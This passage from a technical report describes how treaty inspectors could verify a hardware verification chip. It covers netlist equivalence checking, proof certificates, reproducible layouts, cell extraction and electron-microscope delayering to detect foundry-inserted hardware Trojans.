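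The states can avoid most such disputes by writing the shared RTL in a plain style. Many of the known errors involve the width or sign of a number, so the states could write every width explicitly. Kubavat's checker prints its interpretation of a design in this style for the same reason. To settle the remaining disputes, the agreement could name a formal definition of the language as the authority. *The Simulation Semantics* provides one that corrects the faults the paper identifies in the standard.

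Herklotz and Wickerson suggest another remedy, which is to compare netlists from two different synthesis programs. If one state uses Yosys and the other a program with its own reader, a misreading by either should show up when inspectors compare the two netlists directly. Using a common program is more convenient, but if both states use Yosys, both netlists may contain the same mistake, and the chips would then match each other but not the design that the reviewers approved.

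### Faults in the checker

A checker can also read both designs correctly and still give the wrong result. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three major commercial checkers that compare RTL with SystemC specifications. They generated small programs with no inputs, each of which always produces the same number. They ran each program to get its number, then used the checker to test whether the program matched a circuit that outputs that number.

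In one case, the program's correct output was 1, but the checker treated it as −1. When Pardalos and colleagues gave it a circuit that outputs −1, the checker reported that the circuit was equivalent to the program. They found 16 bugs, 12 of which the vendors confirmed. Nine of the 16 made a checker approve something it should have rejected. These products do a different job from EQY, but chip companies rely on them to approve designs, and they still had serious faults after years of commercial use.

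Inspectors can test their own checker by planting faults in a correct netlist. Kubavat tried this on the rewritten checker by changing the width or sign of one calculation at a time. Of 281 altered translations that compiled, 17 behaved differently from the source in simulation, and the checker accepted none of those. The test covered only one kind of mistake, so inspectors of a verification chip should also swap gates, remove inverters, cross wires and add flip-flops that change an output after a long sequence of events.

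Each state should run at least two checkers, one public and one that it keeps to itself. A rival can study a public checker for blind spots and design a netlist to exploit them, which it can't do with a checker it has never seen. Secrecy need not cause disputes, because if the private checker finds an input sequence that gives a wrong output, the inspecting state can publish the sequence and anyone can replay it in a simulator without seeing the checker.

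### Certificates that a small program can verify

A failed check comes with an example that anyone can test, but a pass usually comes with no evidence that others can check. Solvers can provide that evidence in a certificate, which lists the steps of the proof so that a much simpler program can verify them.

For example, suppose the source computes a AND b, and the netlist uses a NAND gate followed by an inverter. Let c be the source's output and n the output of the NAND gate. The netlist's output is the opposite of n, so it differs from c only if c and n are equal. The solver receives eight clauses, which together describe a disagreement between the two circuits:

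| Clause | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or not c | c is a AND b |
| 2 | b or not c | c is a AND b |
| 3 | not a or not b or c | c is a AND b |
| 4 | a or n | n is a NAND b |
| 5 | b or n | n is a NAND b |
| 6 | not a or not b or not n | n is a NAND b |
| 7 | c or not n | c and n are equal |
| 8 | not c or n | c and n are equal |

A certificate for this problem needs only two lines:

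- Line 9: "not c", from clauses 1, 2, 8 and 6
- Line 10: contradiction, from lines 9, 7, 4, 5 and 3

To check line 9, the program sets c to 1. Clauses 1, 2 and 8 then make a, b and n equal to 1. All three parts of clause 6 are now false, so c must be 0. For line 10, the program sets c to 0. Clause 7 makes n equal to 0, and clauses 4 and 5 then make a and b equal to 1, which contradicts clause 3. No values satisfy all eight clauses, so the circuits always agree.

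The solver had to search for this argument, but the verifying program only follows the listed clause numbers, so it can be short enough for both states to read in full or to write separately. The open solver CaDiCaL can produce certificates in the LRAT format, which contain such lists. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) cites cake_lpr, a certificate checker with a proof of its own correctness, and a method that checks CaDiCaL's certificates faster than the solver finds them. The building state could therefore do the computationally demanding search and give the inspecting state certificates to verify.

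A certificate covers only the clauses, however, and someone must translate the circuits into them. If the building state supplied the clauses, it could leave out the part of the circuit that contains a Trojan, so the inspecting state must write them from its own reading of the source and netlist. If its clauses differ from those the solver used, the clause numbers in the certificate will normally refer to the wrong clauses, and verification will fail.

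*Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) goes further by proving in Lean that the translation itself is correct. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of the proof. The method targets arithmetic circuits, which are hard for SAT solvers. In one version, it replaces a complicated adder inside the circuit with a simpler one and uses a SAT certificate to show that the replacement does not change what the circuit computes. An algebraic certificate covers the rest, and Lean combines the two into a single theorem about the original circuit.

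Those certificates concern logic without memory, but a certificate for a whole chip must also cover every later clock cycle. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (Seufert and Scholl, 2026) describes a checker whose certificate is a statement about the registers of both designs. Another program checks by induction that the statement always holds, and confirms that it guarantees equal outputs. If synthesis has moved registers, the statement must relate one register to several others.

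Seufert and Scholl know of no other dedicated equivalence checker that produces certificates for sequential circuits. The commonly used checkers, such as ABC's, rearrange the designs before comparing them and give no proof that the rearrangement was sound. If a verification chip keeps all its registers in place, inspectors can simply set out to prove that every register in the source equals its partner in the netlist. They could write out the conditions for this and have CaDiCaL certify each one.

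### Rebuilding the netlist and layout from source

If the building state uses open tools, the inspecting state can also rerun them on the shared source and compare the resulting files. A match would show that the building state did not edit the netlist or layout by hand, but it could miss a fault in the tools, since both runs would produce the same error.

The states would first have to fix the exact version of every tool and of every library it uses. Even without tampering, results can change between versions. When Herklotz and Wickerson ran the same designs through four releases of Vivado, some failures disappeared and new ones appeared. The states would also fix the settings, the number of processor threads and the random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices. Each side would then compile the tools itself and run them on its own machines. After every stage,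 the two sides would compare file hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of a file changes. If the hashes agreed after synthesis but differed after placement, the inspectors would know to look for the cause in the placement stage.

Place-and-route runs can differ even when no one has tampered with the tools. Many programs start from a random arrangement or use random numbers to choose between equally good positions, and a slightly different start can lead to a very different layout. Cosgrove and colleagues note that small changes in the input can have the same effect. Parallel threads may finish in a different order, and two computers may round a calculation differently. A layout file can also record its creation date, which changes the hash even if every shape is identical. To get identical runs on different machines, Cosgrove and colleagues used Nix, which fixes the version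 of every program and library involved.

It is unclear whether OpenROAD today produces identical layouts on different machines, so Baker and colleagues' worry about varying results may still apply to it. The states could settle the question for their own design with little computing, since it would be far smaller than Basilisk. Each state could generate the verification chip's layout several times, on different computers and with different thread counts, and fix whatever makes the results differ. If only the dates in the files differ, inspectors can compare the shapes instead of the hashes.

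A state building the chip could run the design tools with thousands of seeds and keep the layout that leaks the most information through its power use or electromagnetic field. Its rival would reproduce that layout exactly and see nothing wrong. To prevent this, each side could commit to a secret random number; once both have committed, they would reveal the numbers and combine them to make the seed. They should do this only after freezing the design and settings. If the layout misses its timing targets, they can repeat the draw and record the reason.

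If exact rebuilding fails, the equivalence check still works, since it accepts any netlist with the right behaviour. But the states would lose a safeguard against hand-picked layouts and would have to rely more on measuring the finished chips.

### Synthesis programs with a proof of correctness

A synthesis program could instead come with a mathematical proof that it never changes a design's behaviour. Lööw's Lutsig has such a proof for a small part of Verilog. Most of its steps, from source to netlist, are proved correct in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The exception is the last step, in which an unproved program picks the FPGA's building blocks and Lutsig checks the result on every run.

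Lutsig could not yet be used to build a verification chip. The 2021 version targets FPGAs and supports addition and comparison but not multiplication. Unverified programs still write out the netlist and do the placement and routing. According to Lutsig's code repository, *Verilog development and verification project for HOL4*, the test suite also uses an unverified program to translate Verilog text into the form that Lutsig accepts. The proof would not cover an error in that translation. In Lööw's main proposed method, designers avoid this step by creating the circuit inside HOL4 and generating the Verilog from it.

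Later work has extended proofs to more steps. Lööw (2022), in *Reconciling Verified-Circuit Development and Verilog Development*, deals with Verilog features that make sense only as descriptions of hardware, not as program code. *A Formally Verified Procedure for Width Inference in FIRRTL* (2026) covers the step that works out how many bits each signal needs in FIRRTL, a language that some hardware compilers use internally. Proving this step is useful because many of the known bugs involve widths.

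In 2026, AI made proofs about hardware much easier to produce. *Rtl2lean* (2026) describes a program that translates SystemVerilog into Lean and uses a language model to help prove facts about the result. It produced 403 theorems about six designs, and Lean checked them all. *QiMeng-TheoremV* (2026) reports that AI agents proved every circuit in its tests, including the PicoRV32 processor, equivalent to a reference design, with Lean proofs of up to 170,923 lines. Rtl2lean could not finish whole-design proofs in the same setup, partly because its translation of PicoRV32 kept expanding the same logic.

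The inspecting state doesn't have to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because Lean's kernel checks every step. But it must read the theorem and confirm that it describes the right source and netlist. It must also trust the program that translates the Verilog into Lean, so such a translator is best used as another independent reader. In one of QiMeng-TheoremV's tests, merging all the modules into one raised the proof time from about 8 hours to more than 13. If the states want proofs like these for their netlists, they should set the synthesis program to keep the module boundaries.

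*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes the most complete attempt so far, a small processor. In five weeks, one person directed a team of AI agents that wrote the software, compiler, hardware design and proofs. Lean's kernel checked the link between the specification and the parts of the design generated from it. In the first version submitted for manufacture, those parts contained 288 of the chip's 902 flip-flops, and the agents had written the RTL for the rest directly.

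Even in Hickey's project, the links between the Lean output, the Verilog and the synthesised netlist were checked by Yosys, not by Lean's kernel. Hickey explains that the kernel could not check them because no general program for importing Verilog into Lean was publicly available in August 2026. Three AI agents each built one of the project's checkers. The checkers disagreed twice and the agents had to find the causes, which is a good reason to use more than one checker. The chip was due to go into a Tiny Tapeout production run in September, with delivery expected in May 2027.

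Building a proved synthesis program for ordinary chips now looks manageable. Lutsig's last step, which is specific to FPGAs, already relies on checking each result, so adapting that step to a foundry's standard cells might not require a new proof of the whole program. AI agents could write much of what is missing. Until such a program exists, checking every netlist remains the practical choice. The check would still be worth doing afterwards, because the state building the chip might not run the proved program.

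### Open and commercial tools

Open tools are clearly easier to audit. Both states can read, compile and change the source, and they can publish any fault they find. Non-disclosure agreements usually cover commercial design tools as well as process kits, and Paderborn University's *Hardware Design with Open-Source EDA Tools and PDKs* notes that users cannot publish the technical details. Open tools can still contain bugs, such as those Herklotz and Wickerson found in Yosys.

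Commercial tools generally give better results than open ones. Quartus Prime was the only program in the 2020 tests that produced no wrong netlists, although Vivado, also commercial, did no better than the newer Yosys release. Commercial programs also tend to produce faster circuits, but Basilisk came close, and the difference is acceptable in a slow verification chip. The open tools are weakest for chips that combine digital and analog circuits. EuroCDP's *Open EDA Tools general version* (2026), a survey from a European chip design programme, finds major gaps there and no established set of tools. This affects blocks such as the random-number source and the pads, which the states have to verify separately anyway.

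The German research project HEP has already used open tools to design a chip with a similar purpose, a security module with a cryptographic accelerator, and IHP manufactured it. According to the science news service idw, the project went from definition to prototype in less than two years.

Access to commercial tools can also depend on politics. In May 2025 the United States began to require licences for sales of chip design software to China, and lifted the requirement about five weeks later. A treaty might last for decades, so a state would be unwise to rely on a checker it could lose in a trade dispute. Linux Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry* describes a related criticism, that European public money meant to reduce dependence on three commercial vendors has gone back to them in licence fees. Nobody can withdraw a copy of Yosys that a state already has, although a state cut off from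 the project would have to maintain its copy alone.

The building state can still use commercial synthesis to get a faster chip, because an open checker can examine the result. But to rebuild the netlist, the inspecting state would need a licence for the same program, and even then it could not compile that program from source. If the agreement relies on rebuilding, it should require open tools for every stage the inspectors will repeat.

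## Checking the cells and the layout against the netlist

An equivalence check takes the behaviour of every cell from a model in the building state's process kit. If the model describes a NAND gate but the shapes in the layout form a NOR gate, the netlist will still pass every proof, and the chip will be wrong wherever that cell appears. Inspectors must therefore work out from the shapes what each cell does, then confirm that the layout connects the cells as the netlist does.

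A kit contains several descriptions of each cell. Andreev (2023), in *OpenPDK status FSiC2023*, lists those in IHP's kit, including the cell's shapes, its outline, a list of its transistors in the SPICE circuit format, and logic models in the Liberty and Verilog formats. Synthesis uses the Liberty file, which gives a logic formula for each output, while EQY uses the Verilog model.

These descriptions can disagree. *An Automated Validation Framework for Power Management and Data Retention Logic Kits* (2024) gives the example of a level shifter, a cell that passes signals between parts of a chip that run at different voltages. Its Verilog model contains a wrong assignment, which simulation exposes using checks generated from the cell's truth table. A solver can also compare the Liberty and Verilog models. But if someone had altered both models in the same way, only the shapes in the cell's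 layout would reveal the change.

### From shapes to a truth table

An extraction program turns shapes into a list of transistors and wires. KLayout's *Layout vs. Schematic (LVS) Overview* explains that KLayout does this purely from the polygons in the layout, without relying on labels or cell names. It works in three steps:

1. Wherever a gate strip crosses a patch of treated silicon, the program records a transistor. The strip is its gate, and the silicon on either side forms its two ends.
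2. The doping layers determine the transistor's type. A p-type transistor conducts when its gate is 0, and an n-type transistor conducts when its gate is 1.
3. Touching shapes on one layer count as a single wire. Wires on different layers join where a contact overlaps both.

For a two-input NAND cell with inputs A and B and output Y, the program should find four transistors:

| Transistor | Type | Gate | Ends |
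|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | p | A | Power and Y |
| P2 | p | B | Power and Y |
| N1 | n | A | Y and an internal wire |
| N2 | n | B | The internal wire and ground |

Inspectors can now treat each transistor as a switch and follow the conducting paths from Y for every combination of inputs:

| A | B | Conducting transistors | Path from Y leads to | Y from the shapes | Y in the kit's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
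| 0 | 0 | P1, P2 | Power | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | P1, N2 | Power | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | P2, N1 | Power | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | N1, N2 | Ground | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree, so the model is right. In every row, Y must also have a path to either power or ground, but not both. A path to both would be a short circuit. With no path to either, Y would keep its old charge for a while, and the gate would behave like a small memory.

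For example, suppose the layout lacks the contact between P2 and the power wire. When A is 1 and B is 0, Y has no path to power or ground. If both inputs were 0 just before, Y stays at 1, which is correct. If both were 1, Y stays at 0, which is wrong. A test could miss the fault, depending on the order of its inputs, but the table shows it directly.

KLayout and Magic, another open layout program, extract the list of transistors but do not derive the truth table from it. Inspectors could do that with a short program of their own or a switch-level simulator such as IRSIM. For larger cells, a solver can prove that the p-type transistors connect the output to power exactly when the n-type transistors do not connect it to ground. In the NAND cell, the output is connected to power when A or B is 0 and to ground when A and B are both 1, and these two conditions are opposites.

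LVS alone would not catch a mismatch between a cell and its logic model. It compares the cell's shapes with the kit's own list of transistors, so if both describe a NOR gate, they match. To find the error, someone has to derive the cell's function and compare it with the logic model.

### How many cells need checking

*SkyWater Foundry Provided Standard Cell Libraries*, from the unofficial SKY130 documentation, describes seven libraries for that process, the largest with nearly 750 cells. According to a design on Tiny Tapeout's website, the high-density library has 437 cells, of which 42 have no output or need special power connections. The other 395 have at most six inputs, so each truth table has at most 64 rows. Checking all 395 cells would therefore take at most 25,280 rows, a trivial amount of computing.

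Many of the cells perform the same logic at different drive strengths. For instance, the high-density library has four versions of the plain two-input NAND. Each version has its own shapes, so each needs its own check. The states could shorten the work by limiting synthesis to a few dozen cells.

Inspectors need to check each cell only once for each version of a kit. A GDSII file normally stores each cell's drawing once and then lists the places where the chip uses it. After checking a cell, inspectors can keep its drawing as a reference and confirm that every later layout contains exactly the same shapes for that cell.

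They should make this comparison on a flattened copy of the layout, in which all the shapes form one drawing. Otherwise, someone could leave the cell's drawing untouched and draw a patch of doping over it from outside, which might disable a transistor. The patch need not connect to anything, so it might not show up as an extra pin on the cell. In *Blackbox Layout Extraction*, a discussion on KLayout's forum, a participant argues that anything attached to a cell from outside does show up this way. That is true of added wires, but not necessarily of doping.

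### Flip-flops and memories

A truth table of inputs and outputs is not enough for a cell that stores a bit. SKY130's high-density library has 60 latches and flip-flops. A latch either follows its input or holds its last value, and a typical flip-flop contains two of them in a row:

| Clock | First latch | Second latch, which drives the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows the input | Holds its value |
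| 1 | Holds its value | Follows the first latch |

The output therefore changes only when the clock rises, and it takes the value that the input had just before. Inspectors can check this from the transistors by cutting the feedback loop in each latch and treating the stored bit as an extra input. The table then has 16 rows, one for each combination of the clock, the data input and the two stored bits. Each row shows what the two latches will hold next.

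The switch model fails in some storage cells because they depend on one transistor overpowering another. In the model, the cell has a path to power and a path to ground at the same time, and the model cannot determine which one sets the value. It also cannot show whether both latches are open for an instant when the clock changes, which could let a value race through. Inspectors would have to simulate the voltages and currents in these cells using the foundry's transistor models, which they can confirm by measuring test chips.

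Writing a bit to SRAM means overpowering the transistors that hold the old one, and reading one means amplifying a small voltage difference between two wires. IHP's largest block has 131,072 bits, or about 786,000 transistors in the bit cells alone, but the cells are copies of one small drawing. Inspectors can simulate that drawing and confirm that the array repeats it exactly. They can check the address decoder as ordinary logic and simulate the amplifiers separately. The whole-chip check can then treat the memory as a black box, as KLayout's guide suggests for RAM blocks.

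### Extracting the whole chip

Foundries require every layout to pass a design rule check, which tests widths, spacings and similar geometry. Passing does not show that the circuit is correct. Semiconductor Technology from A to Z, an online textbook, points out that a missing contact or a pair of swapped terminals may not break any design rule.

LVS covers that gap by extracting a circuit from the complete layout and looking for a one-to-one match with the final netlist. KLayout's *LVS Compare* explains that the program mostly ignores names and identifies each wire by the parts and wires around it. In an inverter, for example, only the input wire connects to the gates of both transistors. Each matched wire helps to identify its neighbours. Where several wires look alike, as in a clock tree, the program guesses a match and goes back if the guess leads to a contradiction.

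Swapping inputs A and B of the NAND cell doesn't change the output, so a design program may swap their wires to shorten the route. But the two inputs differ physically, because N1 is next to the output and N2 is next to ground, so KLayout's LVS check reports a mismatch unless the user declares the two pins interchangeable. Inspectors can use the truth table they derived to decide whether that declaration is safe.

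Other settings need more caution. One command makes KLayout treat two wires as the same, and the KLayout manual warns users to remove the command before the final check because it can mask real errors. Other commands make KLayout ignore a whole class of parts or let a transistor's dimensions differ from the netlist. Inspectors should write these settings themselves and read every extraction rule that comes with the rival's kit.

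Because LVS mostly ignores names, it could also pass a chip whose reset and tamper-alarm pins were swapped. KLayout has an optional command that compares the labels on the chip's pads. Inspectors should turn it on and then compare each pad's position with the agreed pin arrangement.

After LVS, inspectors can convert the extracted circuit into Verilog and run the equivalence check again, directly against the shared RTL. The result would no longer depend on the building state's netlist or on how LVS matched it. Extraction may lose the register names that EQY uses for pairing, but inspectors can restore them from the LVS list of matches. The proof would still not cover the blocks behind wrappers.

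### Gaps in Magic, Netgen and KLayout

Three open programs can do most of this work. Magic extracts circuits, Netgen compares them, and KLayout does both. Krinke (2024), in *Layout Verification Using Open-Source Software*, adds that Magic can calculate the resistance and capacitance of wires, which the timing analysis needs. Foundries usually supply their checking rules in proprietary formats that need expensive software, so an agreement should require rules that the open programs can read.

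According to LibreLane's *Built-in Steps and their Configuration Variables*, LibreLane by default extracts the circuit from the router's record of wires and the outlines of the cells, not from the final GDSII file. This is faster, but it leaves the most serious gap, because it never examines the transistors and a Trojan inside a cell would pass. Inspectors have to switch on extraction from GDSII and make sure no setting replaces cells with black boxes.

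LibreLane can also write the GDSII file with both Magic and KLayout and compare the results shape by shape. If they differ, at least one program's output is wrong. Inspectors should also check where Magic gets its cell drawings. Open_PDKs' *Open-PDKs*, the documentation for a program that prepares foundry files for Magic and Netgen, says the program creates a drawing if it has either a cell's shapes or just its outline.

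Black boxes can hide broken wires as well as Trojans. *Backend Checks*, the chip company Efabless's guide to its pre-manufacture checks, warns that Magic joins a black box's ports by name even if nothing connects them inside. It also describes a check for wires that connect only through the silicon beneath the transistors, which is a poor conductor. The check extracts the circuit twice, once counting the silicon as a conductor and once not, and compares the two. This matters because many cells have no contacts to that silicon and depend on other cells to provide them, as KLayout's *LVS Connectivity* explains. Inspectors must assume at the cell stage that those contacts exist, so they should confirm them here.

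The laygo2 tutorial *Run LVS* says that Magic often extracts only part of a cell that contains other cells, and advises flattening the cell first. It also says that Netgen reads only a restricted form of SPICE. In *Batch Mode LVS Fails on Sky130 with "Netlists don't match"*, a user reports that KLayout rejected an official SKY130 AND cell, even when the reference was a netlist KLayout had just extracted from the same layout. The cause may have been a setup error, but inspectors would need to resolve such failures before accusing anyone.

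A false pass would be worse, so inspectors should run Magic with Netgen, then KLayout separately, and investigate any disagreement. As with the equivalence checker, they should plant faults, such as a missing contact or two swapped wires, and confirm that both checks find them. Basilisk's designers still relied on commercial software for LVS, so the states should try the open programs on a chip of realistic size before writing them into an agreement.

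### What the foundry changes after receiving the layout

The file that passes LVS usually differs slightly from the file the foundry prints. Some foundries add fill shapes themselves. IHP's *Physical & Design Verification* lists separate rules for fill in the silicon, gate and metal layers, and for the seal ring, a wall around the edge of the chip that keeps out cracks and moisture.

Inspectors should ask for the layout before and after these additions. They can subtract one file from the other and confirm that only fill and the seal ring remain. They should then repeat the extraction on the filled file. Metal fill should appear as isolated pieces that touch no wire, and fill in the gate and silicon layers should form no working transistors. Fill also adds a little capacitance to nearby wires, so inspectors should use the filled file for the timing analysis. The simplest arrangement would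 be for the building state to add all the fill with a published script before the handover and forbid the foundry from adding more.

Optical corrections change the masks but are not meant to change the chip. Foundries commonly print 130-nanometre features using light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres, which rounds corners and shortens the ends of lines. To compensate, software moves edges on the mask and adds small extensions at corners and line ends. It may also add lines too thin to print, which sharpen the lines beside them. The mask therefore differs from the layout almost everywhere, and the finished chip should look much more like the layout than like the mask.

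Other changes happen during mask preparation. Designers do not always draw every layer the foundry needs, so the foundry's software calculates some doping masks from the layers they did draw. A small change to one of those calculations could alter transistors all over the chip while the layout file stayed correct. Some foundries also shrink the whole drawing by a fixed percentage. They add alignment marks and test circuits in the narrow strips between chips.

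The inspectors' reference has to allow for each of these changes:

| Change | What the building state provides | How inspectors use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fill and seal ring | Layout before and after, and the scripts that added them | Rerun the scripts, subtract the files and repeat the extraction |
| Optical corrections | The intended printed shapes | Compare the chip with these shapes, allowing for rounded corners |
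| Calculated doping layers | The rule for each layer | Recalculate the layers and include them in the reference |
| Overall shrinkage | The exact factor | Scale the reference before comparing it with the chip |
| Marks and test circuits between chips | Drawings of the strips | Confirm that none of these structures connects to the chip |

To check the masks, inspectors would have to simulate what each one prints, using an optical model that the foundry may refuse to share. They can examine finished chips instead, because an altered mask matters only if it changes what the foundry builds.

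### When the cells' interiors are secret

All these checks need the shapes inside the cells, which ICsprout left out of its first release. *Assura LVS for Standard Cell Library with only Abstract View* (alperro) describes a designer who had only cell outlines and had to treat the cells as black boxes during LVS. The check can then confirm which wires reach which pins, but not what the cells do.

An LVS check that treats a block as a black box may not even confirm the wires to it. A designer who posts on Cadence's forum as TrevorB had received a block from a foundry as an empty outline. With its default options, Cadence's LVS program accepted the layout even when the designer swapped the wires to the block or left them unconnected. The check began to work only after the designer added at least one component to the block's schematic. Inspectors who have to use black boxes should plant such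 errors to test whether their own program detects them.

The simplest solution is for the building state to show the inspectors the shapes in confidence. It would lose little, because inspectors who take finished chips apart will see the cells' interiors anyway. It also needs to disclose only the cells the chip uses, perhaps 40 of ICsprout's 745. Inspectors must keep copies or file hashes so the building state cannot show them one set of cells and manufacture another.

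Alternatively, the two states could draw their own cells for each process. Oklahoma State University has drawn a library for GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre process, according to LIP6's *Free and Open Source Standard Cell Existing Libraries*, and IHP encourages outsiders to create libraries for its own process. Automation also helps. *CellE* (2026) describes a program that finds common patterns in a design, uses existing layout tools to draw a new cell for each one, and keeps the cells that improve the result.

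New cells need testing beside one another, because shapes near the edge of one cell can affect how its neighbour prints. Thirty cells make 900 left-and-right pairs, before counting mirrored versions. *Standard Cell Library Evaluation with Multiple lithography-compliant verification* (2018) describes a script that generates such pairs so engineers can find the weak spots. The states' cells would probably also be larger or slower than the foundry's.

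A test chip can provide evidence about either kind of cell. The Tiny Tapeout design puts 395 SKY130 cells on a chip and lets the user connect any of them to the pins. All the cells receive the same six inputs, and the chip shows their 427 outputs in 54 groups of up to eight. A tester could read the full truth table of every cell that has no memory in 3,456 steps (64 input combinations × 54 groups). An experimental circuit also measures how quickly each cell switches, which could help inspectors check the foundry's delay tables. However, the foundry could build the cells as specified on the test chip and different ones on the verification chip, so these measurements cannot replace checking the shapes.

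A fully open kit, such as SKY130, would avoid the problem, but only on the American side of a Chinese-American pair. Unless ICsprout publishes its cells, China would have to either disclose them to the inspectors or accept cells that the two states drew together.

### Layouts that leave less room for additions

Even a correct layout has empty space where someone at the foundry could add a circuit before making the masks. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) tested whether designers can prevent this by leaving less room. Four teams of 23 designers in total hardened the layouts of six cryptographic circuits, and three attackers then tried to add Trojans to them. Both the teams and the attackers used a free academic kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process.

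The defenders had to preserve each circuit's function, meet its timing limits and follow the layout rules. They could not use filler cells, because an attacker can remove them without affecting the chip. About half their submissions failed at least one of the organisers' checks.

Three methods that worked well were shrinking the chip's outline, tuning the design tools' settings and adding functional cells. In the CAST circuit, cells originally covered 53 percent of the available space, and the fullest hardened version reached 88 percent. The densest layout of any circuit reached about 95 percent. Most teams maintained or improved the quality of the original designs.

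No team kept out every Trojan. The winning team removed all the large gaps from CAST, but the attackers still added one. Knechtel and colleagues later attacked the three best teams' layouts and estimate that attackers could succeed in 84 percent of trials without breaking any timing or layout rule. This refutes earlier claims that a sufficiently full layout leaves no room for a Trojan. The Trojans added less than 0.5 percent to the number of cells, or about 120 at most in CAST, so inspectors cannot rely on a chip's size or total cell count to detect them.

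A dense layout is still useful if inspectors will compare the chip with its file, because an added circuit is more likely to displace existing cells and wires, which leaves more differences to find. The states could agree on a minimum density and, as Knechtel and colleagues recommend, have an independent team attack the layout before approving it. The exercise did not involve manufacturing any chips, and the layout rules of a 130-nanometre process are looser, so the states should run their own trial on the process they intend to use.

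Density could also interfere with rebuilding the layout from source. All four teams had to correct their last layout-rule violations by hand, and rerunning the design tools would not reproduce those corrections. The building state should record any manual edits in a script that the inspectors can read and run.

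## Comparing a finished chip with its own layout

A building state could hand over a correct layout, pass every check on its files and then make its chips from a different layout. To rule this out, inspectors must take finished chips apart, which destroys them, and compare each one with its own layout file after adjusting the file for fill and optical corrections.

### Opening the package and reaching the transistors

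A chip's package contains a thin rectangle of silicon called a die. The transistors are at the top surface of the silicon, and the wiring layers lie above them. Inspectors can reach the transistors from the front, by stripping off the wiring, or from the back, by grinding away the plain silicon underneath.

Inspectors first have to remove the chip's package. Hensoldt Cyber's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a chip supply chain study hosted on the website of Germany's Cyberagentur, lists chemicals, grinding, lasers and ion beams as ways to do this. It also warns that an assembly plant could add an antenna to the package to trigger a Trojan, so inspectors should examine the package before discarding it.

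*Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection* describes how Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues prepared a smart-card chip for electron microscopy. They cut the die out of the card, dissolved the resin around it in fuming nitric acid and rinsed it with acetone and isopropyl alcohol. They then ground down the back until only 1 to 2 micrometres of silicon remained, because the microscope's electrons cannot penetrate a thick layer. A die is not perfectly flat, and its curvature changes during grinding, so the milling machine kept measuring the surface and adjusting to it.

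Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), also imaged chips from the back. They milled the silicon down and etched it with choline hydroxide to expose the underside of the standard cells. In the images, the contacts joining the transistors to the wiring above appear as bright dots.

An ordinary microscope cannot be used for this comparison because light cannot resolve features smaller than about 200 nanometres. A scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across the surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. The beam reaches deeper at higher voltages. Vashistha and colleagues report that, from the back of the chip, a 5-kilovolt beam shows the treated silicon of the transistors, while a 10-kilovolt beam also shows the gate strips and some of the metal above them.

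### Which layers to photograph

An image from the back shows which cell is at each position, but it doesn't show how the wiring connects the cells. In the *allow* example, the NAND gate's inputs are *key valid* and *under limit*. If the foundry connected the second input to the power supply instead of *under limit*, the chip would ignore the limit, but every cell would still look correct in the image.

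To check the wiring as well as the cells, inspectors need images of all these layers:

| Layer | What inspectors compare with the layout | How they reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor silicon and contacts | The type and position of every cell | From the back |
| Gate strips | The position and width of every gate | From the back with a stronger beam, or from the front |
| Each wiring layer | The path of every wire | From the front, after removing the layers above |
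| Vias between wiring layers | The places where wires on different layers join | From the front, after removing the layers above |

The comparison must include the vias, which are the vertical links between wiring layers. A missing via breaks a connection even if the wires above and below it match the layout.

For SKY130, the table has 14 layers: the transistor silicon, the gates, six wiring layers, and six layers of contacts and vias. In *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node*, Patel, Baur and colleagues (2021) polished and etched through a communications circuit with even more: 11 metal layers, 10 via layers, two layers of gate material and the transistor silicon. They then reconstructed the full design from the images. The thinnest copper layers were 136 nanometres thick, so a slight tilt in the polishing would have exposed parts of two layers at once. Patel and colleagues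 adapted their method from an earlier one for 130-nanometre chips, the same node size as SKY130 and IHP's process.

Hensoldt Cyber recommends using a separate die for each stage of the stripping because thickness varies between dies. A full check of a SKY130 chip could therefore use up as many as 14 chips. Using separate dies would also let inspectors run several microscopes at once.

The microscope time is manageable for a small chip. *A Real-World Metal-Layer SEM Image Dataset with Partial Labels* contains images of the second metal layer of a real chip, taken at about 15 nanometres and 3 microseconds per pixel. Each image covers about 60 by 52 micrometres and overlaps its neighbours by 10 percent. At these settings, imaging one square millimetre of one layer takes about 400 images and just under five hours. Imaging 14 layers of a 4-square-millimetre verification chip would take about 11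 days on one microscope, plus the time to move and refocus between images.

Software then traces the outline of every wire and via, and inspectors compare these shapes with each layer of the GDSII file. They could also extract a circuit from the traced shapes and compare it with the netlist, as they did with the layout.

Hensoldt Cyber warns that a netlist recovered from images will contain some mistakes, normally in less than 1 percent of it. On a chip with 50,000 cells, that could mean hundreds of errors. But this figure is for recovering an unknown circuit. Treaty inspectors already have the layout to compare against, so they can photograph each mismatch again.

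This kind of inspection need not be limited to old manufacturing processes. Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues (2025) describe RESEC, a project to develop a complete method for recovering circuits from chips made at 40 nanometres and below, partly so that customers can physically verify trusted chips.

### From thousands of images to one map

Inspectors have to balance speed against image quality. A wider field of view covers the chip in fewer images but blurs small features. If the beam stays longer on each pixel, the image has less noise, but the scan takes longer and electric charge may build up on the surface and distort the picture. Vashistha and colleagues measured how long it takes to scan one layer of a die 1.5 millimetres square, in images of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels:

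| Width of one image | Size of one pixel | Scan at 3.2 microseconds per pixel | Scan at 32 microseconds per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 micrometres | 244 nm | 2 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 100 micrometres | 49 nm | 52 minutes | 10 hours 45 minutes |
| 20 micrometres | 10 nm | 21 hours 42 minutes | 11 days |

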